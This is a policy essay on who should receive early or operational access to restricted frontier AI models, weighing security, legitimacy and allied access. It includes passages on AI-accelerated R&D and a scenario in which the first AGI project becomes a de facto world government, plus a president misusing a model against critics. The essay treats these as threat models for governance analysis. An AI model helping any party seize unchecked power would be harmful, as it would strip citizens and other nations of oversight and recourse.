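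This is good evidence that an outside tester adds to the developer's work. It is weaker evidence that a British tester adds to an American one, because showing that would require comparing what AISI and CAISI each found in the same model. The two could complement each other, since their examiners know different secrets and study different networks. Fable's launch offers some support for having more testers, because Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak after AISI and others had tested the model.

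The leak formula can also describe the benefit of adding testers. If each tester has a 50 per cent chance of finding a particular fault, and they work independently, two have a 75 per cent chance of finding it between them and five have a 96.9 per cent chance. The second tester adds 25 percentage points, but the ninth adds only 0.2, while adding 1.7 points of leak risk at the assumed 2 per cent leak rate. These figures suggest that a few testers provide most of the benefit, but they cannot determine the right number, because the harm from a leak and from a missed fault may differ greatly.

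Testers who use the same methods tend to miss the same faults, so members of the international testing network would find more if each also ran its own tests. For the same reason, losing AISI could mean missing more faults than losing one of several similar American contractors. The White House's September request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). AISI, the most experienced foreign tester of those models, would have been unable to test them until American officials had finished.

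### What allied defenders protect

Operational access for foreign defenders could also protect Americans, who depend on software and services that foreigners maintain. A few weeks after the 2017 worm, an attack that Chatham House attributes to a Russian-backed group caused even more damage. It spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to multinational companies, including the American drug maker Merck. Ukrainian defenders had far more reason to examine that program than American agencies did.

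The benefit of adding defenders probably levels off more slowly than the benefit of adding testers. Nine teams testing the same model will increasingly find the same faults, but nine national agencies scanning their own networks will examine different systems. Some of the flaws they find will be in software that Americans also use.

No allied government appears to have published a case in which a restricted model helped it repair something that American agencies relied on. Anthropic's count of the flaws its Glasswing partners found does not show what allied governments contributed. In July 2026 AISI described a small example, in which its engineers had used frontier models to look for security mistakes in the platform where it tests those models. American developers benefit directly if that platform is harder to break into.

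Withholding a model also protects Americans for a limited time, perhaps only a few months. AISI found that leading models with public weights performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A gap remains, since AISI and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models.

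### Whether numbers or terms matter more

The security risk of testing access depends more on its terms than on the number of testers. Testers can work on a hosted model without putting another copy of the weights at risk, and AISI could correct most of the causes of its July accident without reducing the number of testers. The number matters more after the first few teams, when another is unlikely to find much but could still leak a jailbreak or lose control of an exercise.

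The terms of operational access matter more if someone can enforce them. An agency adds a fairly small risk if it may scan only its own networks, must report flaws quickly and loses its account on a fixed date. Fixing the flaws it finds may also protect Americans. If nobody can check what the agency does, each recipient is another possible attacker, and Washington should care more about which governments have access than about where the servers are.

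The number of recipients matters more for **custody of the weights**, once a developer or government has decided to hand out copies. Any holder could leak the model, and the risk accumulates for as long as the copies exist. If nine governments each kept a copy for five years, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 60 per cent. The original model might be obsolete by the time it leaked, but if the holders received every successor, a thief could take a current one. Better security could reduce the yearly risk, but it could not recover a stolen copy.

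## Which recipients can claim legitimacy

A government that guards a model perfectly may still have no good claim to it. Such a claim depends on legitimacy, which *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines as the right to rule. Legitimacy differs from popularity because people can wrongly believe that an institution has this right. It is also a less demanding standard than justice. People disagree so deeply about justice that they could hardly cooperate on any institution if they supported only those they thought fully just.

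Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which makes rules for its members. A government that receives a frontier model makes no rules by using it, but it gains power over anyone whose networks it could protect or attack. Three tests help to judge its claim to that power:

- **Authorisation.** Who gave the recipient the right to the model, and were they entitled to give it?
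- **Accountability.** Who can find out what the recipient does, and correct or remove it?
- **Inclusion.** Do the people affected have a say?

A recipient has to do better on these tests as its powers grow. A team that examines a hosted model and warns ministers has little effect on anyone abroad, while an intelligence service with operational access could break into a foreign ministry.

| Recipient | Rough share of the world's people | Who authorises it | Who can correct it |
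|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 4% | American voters | Voters, Congress and courts |
| Five Eyes governments | 6% | Five electorates, each for its own government | Each country's own institutions |
| MacAskill's nine founders | 9% | Nine elected governments | The founders, through their votes |
| A UN body | Nearly everyone, through governments | Member states, many of them undemocratic | Member states, through budgets and appointments |

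### A home government and its friends

American voters chose their president, but an election authorises him only in very general terms. Trump set up early access by executive order, and Congress has passed no law on who should receive the models or what recipients may do with them.

Accountability requires more than elections. Grant and Keohane (2005) argue in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* that people need a standard for judging officials, information about what those officials did and a way to penalize them. American voters can penalize officials, but they lack much of the standard and the information while the August framework stays secret.

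Grant and Keohane also describe two rival views of who is entitled to judge those in power, either the people who gave them that power or the people affected by it. Inside a democracy these are mostly the same people, so one election can satisfy both views, but they are different people when a government's decisions affect another country. The Canadians who lost access to Mythos in June, for example, had not given the Commerce Department its power and could not take it away.

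Foreigners have few other ways to correct a very powerful democracy. In Grant and Keohane's account, the only consistent checks on such a state are its peers' disapproval and damage to its reputation. France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but the United States invaded anyway. Elections can even make things worse, since a government may please its voters at foreigners' expense.

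Giving allies guaranteed access as well makes the recipients accountable to voters in more countries. If Britain's AISI misused a model, members of Parliament could question the responsible minister, whatever the White House wanted. But the allies choose one another, and Brazilians and Kenyans have not asked the Five Eyes to look after their interests. No Five Eyes government is likely to lose an election for neglecting them.

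Close cooperation can also weaken accountability within the group. Grant and Keohane consider networks in which central bankers, counterterrorism officials or other officials from several countries deal with each other directly. Outsiders often cannot tell who authorised these networks, and the public sees little of their work. Members may restrain one another if their interests differ, but may collude if they are too alike.

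One of the main reasons to include allies was that their officials might expose American misuse of a model. British and Australian officials are less likely to do so because their intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets with American ones for 80 years and are fairly similar to them. A group that also included the Netherlands or South Korea might be a better check because its members would trust each other a little less.

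### A say for everyone affected

The inclusion test comes from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the Roman law code of Justinian. The American political scientist Robert Dahl revived it in 1970 and saw at once how widely it might apply. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

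The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts something close to that conclusion. Song (2012) explains Goodin's reasoning in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*. We can't know whom a decision affects until we know what the decision is, but that depends on who takes part in making it. Canada's exclusion in June is an example. If officials had exempted Canadian cyber defenders, the directive would have affected them much less, so waiting for the result could not have settled whether they had a right to a say. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for most important decisions means nearly everyone in the world.

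Song thinks a global electorate would undermine democracy. Citizens are political equals only if they have secure rights and real opportunities to influence decisions, and states are the institutions that provide these. Citizens also need enough solidarity to listen to one another and accept compromises, and they need representatives who clearly answer to them. An electorate of eight billion people would have little of this. Song therefore argues that a state's territory should normally set the boundary of its electorate.

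Other critics attack the principle itself. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if people's interests give them a right to take part, it is not obvious that they should have equal rights. The principle also excludes people whom a decision does not affect. An American whose bank had already repaired its systems might have less at stake in a decision about Mythos than a Kenyan whose bank had not, and so might deserve a smaller say in her own government's decision.

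It is also unclear why being affected should matter so much. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that those who use the principle to support global democracy do not specify what is wrong with affecting people who had no say. A software company may lose customers because a frontier model does the same job better, but few people would give the company a vote on the model's release.

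One alternative is to give a say only to people whom a government coerces, rather than to everyone it affects. This would distinguish more sensibly between uses of a model. A foreign ministry would have a strong complaint if the NSA used Mythos to break into its networks, and a much weaker one if CAISI tested the model. But Song doubts that this narrows the electorate much, because powerful states coerce so many people abroad.

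These objections count more against giving everyone an equal vote than against giving outsiders any voice. Fung and Gray describe weaker versions of the principle, in which a serious effect on people without influence is a warning that something may be wrong. Officials might then have to consider those people's interests without giving them a vote. The political theorist David Miller, whom Song discusses, would let representatives of affected foreigners speak to another country's legislature before it acts.

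The Commerce Department could adopt a modest version of this. It would hear an allied cyber agency's case before withdrawing a model from it, or within a few days afterward if the danger was urgent. Canada could still lose, but officials would have to know what they were taking away and give a reason. Someone who thinks coercion requires an equal say would find this inadequate, though it would give allies more than any of them had in June.

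### A state's duty to its own citizens

The opposing view is that a government's first duty is to its own people. Few Americans would object if their government repaired the software that pays American pensions before helping Belgium repair its pension software. It is harder to explain why this priority is right and how far it extends.

Goodin (1988), in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, derives special duties to fellow citizens from duties to everybody. If a hundred bathers swim out to rescue one drowning person, they will get in each other's way, so a beach appoints a lifeguard. A hospital likewise gives each patient a doctor instead of asking every doctor to spend a few minutes with every patient. In Goodin's account, states divide the work of protecting humanity in much the same way, and each has special responsibility for its own citizens.

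This justifies a head start for the home government, but with limits. The special duty derives from general ones, so stronger general duties can override it. Goodin points out that states must sometimes treat foreigners more carefully than citizens. Under customary international law, for example, a government may let a factory's fumes damage its own people's property but not property across the border. He also thinks states may put their own citizens first only if everyone else has a competent protector.

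The Canadian cyber security centre is that protector for Canadian hospitals. On Goodin's view, the US government had no duty to defend the hospitals itself, but it had a reason not to leave the centre without the tools to defend them. An American official might reply that withholding help is different from doing harm, and that the June directive left the centre no worse off than it had been at the start of the month.

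Other countries have a stronger claim to frontier AI for their own defence if an American company releases a dangerous model than if it keeps the model locked away, because the release makes attacks easier everywhere.

Some philosophers give the duty to compatriots a firmer basis. Citizens obey the same laws and pay for the same police and armed forces, so they may owe one another things they do not owe to outsiders, however well protected the outsiders are. This would support a longer head start. It would also strengthen the American public's claim to know what its government does with the models, since the public's cooperation creates the duty.

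### A small group that admits it is unrepresentative

In Forethought's plan for Intelsat for AGI, Will MacAskill concedes that the group of nine founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He accepts it because it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control, and he fears the alternative of one country making all the decisions. He considers such a project more legitimate than an American one but less legitimate than one under the United Nations.

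This position can be respectable because legitimacy does not require full justice. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people should support a flawed institution if it avoids serious injustices such as human rights violations, does more good than the available alternatives and lives up to its stated purposes. A project that kept nine governments informed and stopped any one of them from using a model alone might meet these conditions.

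The founders would have to show that their group was better than regulated private development, as well as a single nation in charge. MacAskill compares his project with both, and concedes that an international project would be more centralised than private development and could concentrate power more.

They also could not rely much on the consent of other countries. Buchanan and Keohane argue that when a weak democracy joins the WTO, its consent proves little, because staying out would hurt it so much. MacAskill's plan puts similar pressure on outsiders. Kenya, for example, would have to give up training frontier models to be in good standing. It would lose its trade in AI if it refused, so its signature would not show that it thought the arrangement was fair.

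MacAskill would give outsiders benefits, including a share of the profits, but these benefits don't give them a say. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board. If every country were in good standing, India, with roughly 18 per cent of the world's people, would receive about 0.9 per cent of the equity for free. Even if that counted as investment, India would have to buy more to get a seat.

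The draft treaty at least makes its arrangements temporary. Members would agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Buchanan and Keohane consider such openness to revision essential because nobody yet knows what a new global institution should do. The promise to renegotiate would be worth more if the treaty included non-members in the talks, since otherwise the founders would again decide who counted.

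### A body with almost everyone in it

A UN body would include far more people, but only through their governments. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a dictatorship has no legitimacy to pass on, so its consent adds nothing to an institution's right to rule. Requiring every state to consent would be worse, because it would give tyrants a veto. They would presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their people's rights continue to consent to it.

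Even democratic consent weakens when many steps separate voters from a decision. A voter in Ghana elects a president, whose government appoints a diplomat, who helps to choose a director, whose staff decide which hospital networks to scan first. By the last step the voter has almost no influence. National agencies have the same problem, but an international body adds several more steps.

Grant and Keohane reject the common criticism that international officials answer to nobody. They argue that bodies such as the World Bank are more accountable in many ways than powerful states are, because states supervise them closely and can withhold their money. But these bodies answer mainly to the governments that fund them. Senior World Bank officials who antagonised Washington badly enough had to resign. A UN body that held Mythos might therefore be closely supervised and still do little for people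 whose governments had no influence over its budget.

### What excluded governments want

Most of the governments that objected to American restrictions in 2026 asked to join the trusted group rather than for universal access. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported that, after the June directive, the European Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She also said the cut-off showed why Europe had to depend less on foreign technology.

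The Commission bases its argument on Europe's reliability as an ally, which is different from the all-affected principle. This argument would help ENISA, but not a Kenyan agency that has the same vulnerable software and no alliance to cite. If the Union got access on these terms, it might have less reason to ask for access for a wider group.

The United Arab Emirates wanted to help make the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted and strategic partners should be involved so that countries applied similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". This is a strong argument about inclusion, but the UAE's government is weak on authorisation because voters do not choose its rulers. Admitting the UAE would add a state to the group without giving the people who live there much control.

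Governments with less bargaining power have mainly worked through the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. These give countries without frontier developers a place to learn about the technology and state their concerns, but neither gives anyone access to a model.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. American voters have reason to worry about officials they cannot remove, but the objection is much weaker against a body that only tests models or hears complaints, since Congress and the president would keep their powers. The United States has also accepted outside judgement before, at the WTO, which Grant and Keohane describe as a rare case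 in which powerful states let an international body supervise them. Washington has since blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court.

### When a company chooses the recipients

Before governments intervened, Anthropic decided who could use Mythos. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls Anthropic's caution reasonable but argues that democracies should not have to depend on it. Another company might release a similar model to everyone, or even publish its weights.

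A company's authorisation comes from owning the model, which normally entitles it to choose its customers. But no public gave it the job of deciding which countries' hospitals to protect first. Its shareholders can replace its directors, though Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a company profits at outsiders' expense. Customers can punish a famous brand by leaving, but a hospital that never received the model is not a customer and can't use that threat.

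A company may choose recipients more inclusively than a government. Anthropic chose its new Glasswing partners in many countries based on how much harm an attack on them could do. The list that Lutnick approved on 26 June contained only American institutions. Anthropic considered foreigners' interests when the US government did not, although it gave them no more say in the decision than the government did.

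Fung and Gray explain that some supporters of the all-affected principle apply it to companies as well as governments. A developer could partly meet it by publishing its criteria, letting rejected applicants appeal and reporting which regions it had left out. These reforms would be useful, but the company could abandon them whenever they became expensive.

A state has the better claim when it chooses under a published law, because citizens can read the law, courts can enforce it and a legislature can change it. The September request to withhold models from AISI had none of these advantages. Officials used public authority to influence a company's decision, then left the company to appear responsible for it. Nobody outside the conversation could tell whom to hold responsible, so the decision is hard to call more legitimate than one Anthropic made alone under its own published criteria.

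## Whether early access makes one nation's advantage permanent

A government that receives a model 30 days before everyone else normally loses its advantage when the others get it. Early access matters much more if the advantage lasts. It could last if the leading country's AI keeps improving faster than its rivals', or if other countries come to rely on AI that the leading country can cut off. A president could also gain a lasting advantage within the leading country by using the head start to weaken the people who might otherwise have removed him.

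### What a lead of a few months is worth

If a capability doubles every d months, a country that is L months ahead has a model that is better by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The 30-day window in Trump's June order falls in the top row. If capability doubles every four months, the window gives American agencies a model about a fifth better than everyone else's.

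Four months is close to the pace that METR (2026), the American evaluator, has measured. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon of the best models doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. At the faster rate, a six-month lead means a time horizon about four times as long. These figures are rough, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and the trend changed when it changed the tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons had since become harder to measure.

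If two countries' AI capabilities grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio grows if the leader can use its AI to help build the next model and the follower has no equally good AI to use. Suppose two countries start level, but one doubles its capability every two months and the other every four. After a year, the first has doubled six times and the second three times, so the first is 8 times as capable. After two years, it is 64 times as capable.

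There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. The evaluators estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

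Outsiders can't easily check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

A developer gains a compounding lead by using its models to help build their successors, and a government that receives a finished model a month early does not share in that lead. CAISI's examiners do not train the next Claude, and Anthropic would get the same help from its internal models even if no government had access. Early access affects the compounding mainly when officials use it to delay a release, because foreign developers then have to work with older tools for longer.

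### When a better model becomes power

Doubling a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, does not double a country's power. METR estimated a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A government with sole use of Opus 4.5 could have given it programming jobs about 50% longer than GPT-5 could handle, but that would not have let the government dictate terms to a country using GPT-5.

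Early access can make a nation's advantage permanent only if the lead is in something that decides a contest and the leader acts before rivals catch up. Hacking is the best fit. An attack can take hours, and one flaw unknown to the defender may be enough, so even a lead by a factor of 1.19 could sometimes matter.

Industry is slower. In his interview with Reed (2026), Anton Leicht gave the example of a country whose AI finds a better material a few months before Europe's does. If both need 24 months to get a product off the production line, the early discovery hardly matters. He thinks this could change as factories automate. The leader would then build, test and improve its products sooner in every round, and might patent each discovery before anyone else made it.

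### The first developer as a world government

In the most extreme form of lasting advantage, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a Forethought research note, that this could happen without anyone having planned it.

The argument for a permanent advantage starts from the assumption that developers can make an AGI do what they intend. Somebody then has to decide what it should do, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would also control any systems the AGI built. If AI then improved itself quickly enough (an "intelligence explosion"), the project would soon have superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The project might use it to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop rivals from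 developing superintelligence. Nobody could then force the project to give power back, though it could choose to, for example by publishing the weights.

MacAskill and Hadshar call these abilities speculative. They claim only that nobody can rule out the scenario, and that it depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, long and concentrated in one project. They think a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its home government starts with far more force and can take it over. A government project has no higher authority that can take it over, but other states could still threaten war or withhold parts for making chips unless they received the weights.

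Guaranteed access would make it easier for the home government to seize an AI company, because a president whose officials test every model will know early when a company has become worth seizing. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the government to intervene in any case, and would prefer that it follow rules agreed in advance with other countries rather than act in a hurry.

The need for physical production is one obstacle to the scenario. An army needs factories, metal and electricity, and the machines that print advanced chips come from the Netherlands. METR did not find a bottleneck, but its finding concerns research inside one company and is not evidence about industrial production. Persuasion, sabotage and political manoeuvre need much less equipment, so production bottlenecks would slow these routes to domination less than military ones.

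### How far behind the followers are

The other main objection is that competitors soon catch up. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading ones are mostly Chinese.

Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. In October 2025 it had estimated the gap at about three months. CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber skills alone, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. These groups used different tests, so the figures do not establish that the gap is growing, but they give little reason to think it is about to close.

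A lead of four to seven months leaves little time to take over the world. With a doubling time of four months, it puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2 to 3.4. But if progress speeds up, the same lead in months becomes a much larger advantage. A follower four months behind would trail by a factor of 4 with a two-month doubling time and 16 with a one-month doubling time. To keep that factor from growing as progress speeds up, the follower would have to shorten its lag.

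These measurements also start from the day a closed model goes on sale. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.5 for about three months before releasing it. If an internal model is three months ahead of the public frontier, open models are at least seven months behind the internal model.

Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) argues that followers may not keep up if only the American government and a few favoured buyers can use the best models, because nobody else could distil them or even see what they can do. Meanwhile, the leading companies' programming agents would help those companies extend their lead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also cautions that open models may not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts funding trouble for Chinese open-weight developers and considers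 closed models more dependable than open ones with similar scores.

Countries that trail in AI can still do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Being ahead would not be enough for a country that wanted to rule the others. It would also have to stop them from using such models.

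To limit the lead, Forethought has proposed that the United States pause frontier development for a month when AI crosses agreed thresholds, and call other nations together to draft treaties. If rivals kept working during the pause, the advantage of a country with a six-month lead would fall from 2.8-fold to 2.4-fold with a four-month doubling time, but from 64-fold to 32-fold with a one-month doubling time. The pause would therefore reduce the leader's advantage most when the treaties were most urgent. Forethought is unsure that such an agreement could be enforced.

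### Relying on a supply that can be cut

Dependence can last even if the leading nation's advantage doesn't compound. A hospital that has built its work around an American model is in trouble if the model disappears, whether the next best one is a month or a year behind. The June 2026 cut-off made this clear to governments that had given it little thought.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that Europe, Japan and South Korea will depend on foreign AI, and examines how to keep that dependence from becoming subordination. A subordinate country would remain formally independent, but outsiders would control the systems that its hospitals, industry and armed forces ran on.

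The supplier's leverage depends on the customer's alternatives. A country that loses Fable today can switch to an open model that is perhaps four to seven months behind. That is a setback, but having the option limits what Washington can demand in return for restoring access. Washington could demand more if that option disappeared.

American policy could make the country's early advantage permanent. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, which notes that the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models. If it asked its allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply of AI and their reserve. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests hedging with AI from several countries, which would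 be difficult under such a rule.

Washington may also discourage allies from building alternatives together. According to Brookings, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter in August that would bar recipients from combining Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint European and Japanese project. The draft was undated and Reuters could not confirm whether anyone would send it, so it is evidence only of what some officials were considering.

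Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain cannot compete with the United States and China in building frontier models. They would rather Britain run foreign models locally, out of reach of a "foreign kill switch", and negotiate access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. They also want Britain to keep spending on ordinary security, since the AI-assisted attacks known so far have exploited unpatched systems and default passwords.

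Running a model locally would protect Britain only if Britain held the weights, which would bring security risks. Britain would also be asking Washington to give up its power to cut off access just after Washington had found a use for it.

### The price of escape

Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou because they, like Europe, feared losing the GPS signal. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that unexplained restrictions on AI could likewise lead the supplier's allies to duplicate at great expense what they used to buy.

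Leicht estimates the cost of an allied frontier model, but warns that he is no expert on chips and data centres and that his figures are reliable only to the order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as energy subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Renting computers until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
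| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign programming agents | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

The average of about $125 billion a year is large for governments but small for the industry. Brookings reports that five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Leicht told Reed that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the total cost.

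Besides money, the project would need around 3 million advanced chips from Nvidia, an American company. An administration that restricted Fable would have good reason to restrict the chips needed to build a rival. Leicht proposes that the whole coalition threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials, mainly to get Nvidia to argue the coalition's case in Washington. But he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees. That would leave the European Union, Canada and Australia.

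If everything went well, the allies might have a frontier model two years after starting. They would need it most if capabilities were doubling every month or two, but in those two years the leader might become unassailable. If capabilities double every four months and open models stay close to the frontier, the allies can manage without their own. Leicht makes a similar argument about projects that aim to stay a little behind the frontier, which he thinks are useless if Washington withholds the best models and unnecessary if it does not. He concludes that the full frontier project probably won't happen.

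A less ambitious plan, from guywj's reply to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, is for the same countries to pool their bargaining power to negotiate for access. If the coalition fell apart, they would find out before spending $500 billion. Brookings also proposes a less ambitious plan, in which they would share computing power and some large training runs, and concentrate on AI for power grids, railways and hospitals, where buyers care who controls the system. That would still cost several hundred billion dollars, and some of it would remain vulnerable because it relies on American chips. Japan's Noetra project, for instance, plans to train its models for robots on about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

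Allies that depend on American AI do try to build alternatives, but for the next few years these efforts are more likely to improve an ally's bargaining position than to end its dependence. A guarantee of American access could even weaken the efforts, because a government that already has the model is unlikely to pay to build another. An ally that accepts a guarantee should therefore ask for enough notice before access ends to move its essential services elsewhere, and should keep its alternatives working.

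### A president with a head start

Early access to a model can have lasting effects on domestic politics, even though a lead over foreign rivals ends when they catch up. If a president uses the model to win an election unfairly, or to remove officials who could investigate him, he keeps that advantage after the opposition has bought the same model. The timing of early access then matters more than its length, and 30 days before an election could be more useful to him than six months after it.

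A leader with early access might have the model search old statutes for emergency powers and draft orders faster than anyone could challenge them in court. He might also have an agency use it to look for flaws in the computers of journalists or an opposing party. His opponents would be at a small disadvantage in legal work, since their lawyers could use a public model that was only a month older. They would be at a larger disadvantage in hacking, because safeguards would block the public version from helping them.

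Release does not remove this difference. By the formula above, an opposition party with Fable 5 would have been zero months behind an agency with Mythos 5, but Fable's stronger safeguards would have kept the party from doing what the agency could. There are good reasons to keep Mythos away from the public, but doing so leaves an executive branch with a permanent advantage over its critics unless some of them, or someone independent, can see how the branch uses the model.

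Davidson's doubt that exclusive access would be enough for a coup applies here too. Neither the June directive nor the September request involved any known use of a model against domestic opponents. Leicht, a critic writing in the days after the ban, describes the American executive as volatile and guided by personal loyalties, and Congress as too paralysed to restrain it. That judgement concerns how officials make decisions about AI more than what they would do with it.

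### Whether allies restrain the president or join him

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that several governments would be safer than one, and offer a simple calculation. Suppose any democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian impulses. If n leaders share control and all of them would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance is:

0.2^n

For one leader it is 20 per cent, for two it is 4 per cent, and for four it is 0.16 per cent.

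The calculation assumes that the four governments would turn authoritarian independently of one another. A commenter on the note doubted this, since people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their compatriots, and one political movement could win in several countries. If a crisis or movement had a 5 per cent chance of turning all four governments authoritarian together, the risk would be at least 5 per cent, about thirty times the figure in the simple model.

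The other assumption, about which governments the exponent counts, matters more. It should count only those whose refusal would stop the project. An ally that uses a hosted model cannot stop the American president from using it too, so four such allies leave the chance at 20 per cent. They may make misuse easier to discover, but discovering misuse is a weaker check than being able to veto it, and an ally that could lose its own access the next day has a reason to keep quiet.

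Allies with a real veto would check the president more effectively, but they would also be a greater danger to countries outside the consortium. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that a consortium would have more military power than the United States alone and might contain the entire chip supply chain. Outsiders would lose the countries most able to threaten the leader on their behalf. If the Netherlands were a member, for example, Brazil couldn't hope that the Dutch would withhold chip-making machines to protect it.

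They still prefer a coalition of democracies, partly because of how many people it would represent. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, and going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This is a fair reason to fear a dictator more than a bloc, but it doesn't show that the bloc is harmless, because someone outside it has no more say under eight governments than under one. Even within the bloc, a few people may make the decisions for a large population.

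For countries without early access, how long the exclusive period lasts matters more than which countries share it. If the United States and eight allies get a model six months before Kenya, Kenya is as far behind as it would be if the United States had it alone, and more governments can take advantage of the delay. Cutting the delay to one month would help Kenya more than giving another ally early access.

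MacAskill and Hadshar would offer outsiders assurances about sovereignty, but these are hard to make credible when one side could disarm the other. The value of a temporary arrangement also depends on the rule for replacing it. MacAskill and Hadshar want fixed voting shares so that no country can gain votes by rapidly multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens. They admit, however, that fixed shares could become very disproportionate over time. If the members failed to agree on new terms and the old ones continued, an advantage from the first years of AGI would become permanent by default.

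### Legislatures and courts

Congress can refuse a president money, compel officials to testify and remove him from office, and a judge can order an agency to stop. These powers, which no ally has, are of limited use if members of Congress and judges do not know what a model can do or how the executive is using it.

Congress would need its own technical staff with testing access so that it did not have to rely on the administration's claims. The regulators proposed in the three main AI bills would not provide an independent check, because they would belong to the Commerce Department and answer to the president. Operational access would let the same congressional staff use a frontier model to search budgets and executive orders for what officials had left out. Records of how agencies use their own models might be the most useful thing to give them, though, since a president who misused Mythos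 would leave traces there first.

Leicht's complaint about Congress is the obvious objection, since a majority from the president's party may not want to scrutinize the administration. The minority's staff would also need a right to access, though they would need only a hosted model and would have to meet the same security standards as an agency.

METR's work at Anthropic is a small precedent. Its evaluators saw confidential evidence, published their main conclusions and were allowed to say that the company had redacted much of the supporting material. Congressional staff could report on the executive branch in the same way, with a right to show the redacted parts to a committee in private.

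Courts are limited in a different way because they wait for someone to bring a case. Anyone whose computers an agency has secretly searched would not know to sue, and the one known lawsuit over the June ban ended before any judge ruled. Courts would do more if agencies needed their permission before using a restricted model against anyone in the United States. The judge would also need a technical adviser with access to the model, or would have little choice but to believe the agency's description of it.

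These powers would probably add more restraint on a president than giving another friendly government access would. Allies matter most if the president has already captured the domestic institutions, or if those institutions have no examiners as good as AISI's. In either case, British findings about an American model would be most useful if the minority in Congress had a right to receive them without going through the White House.
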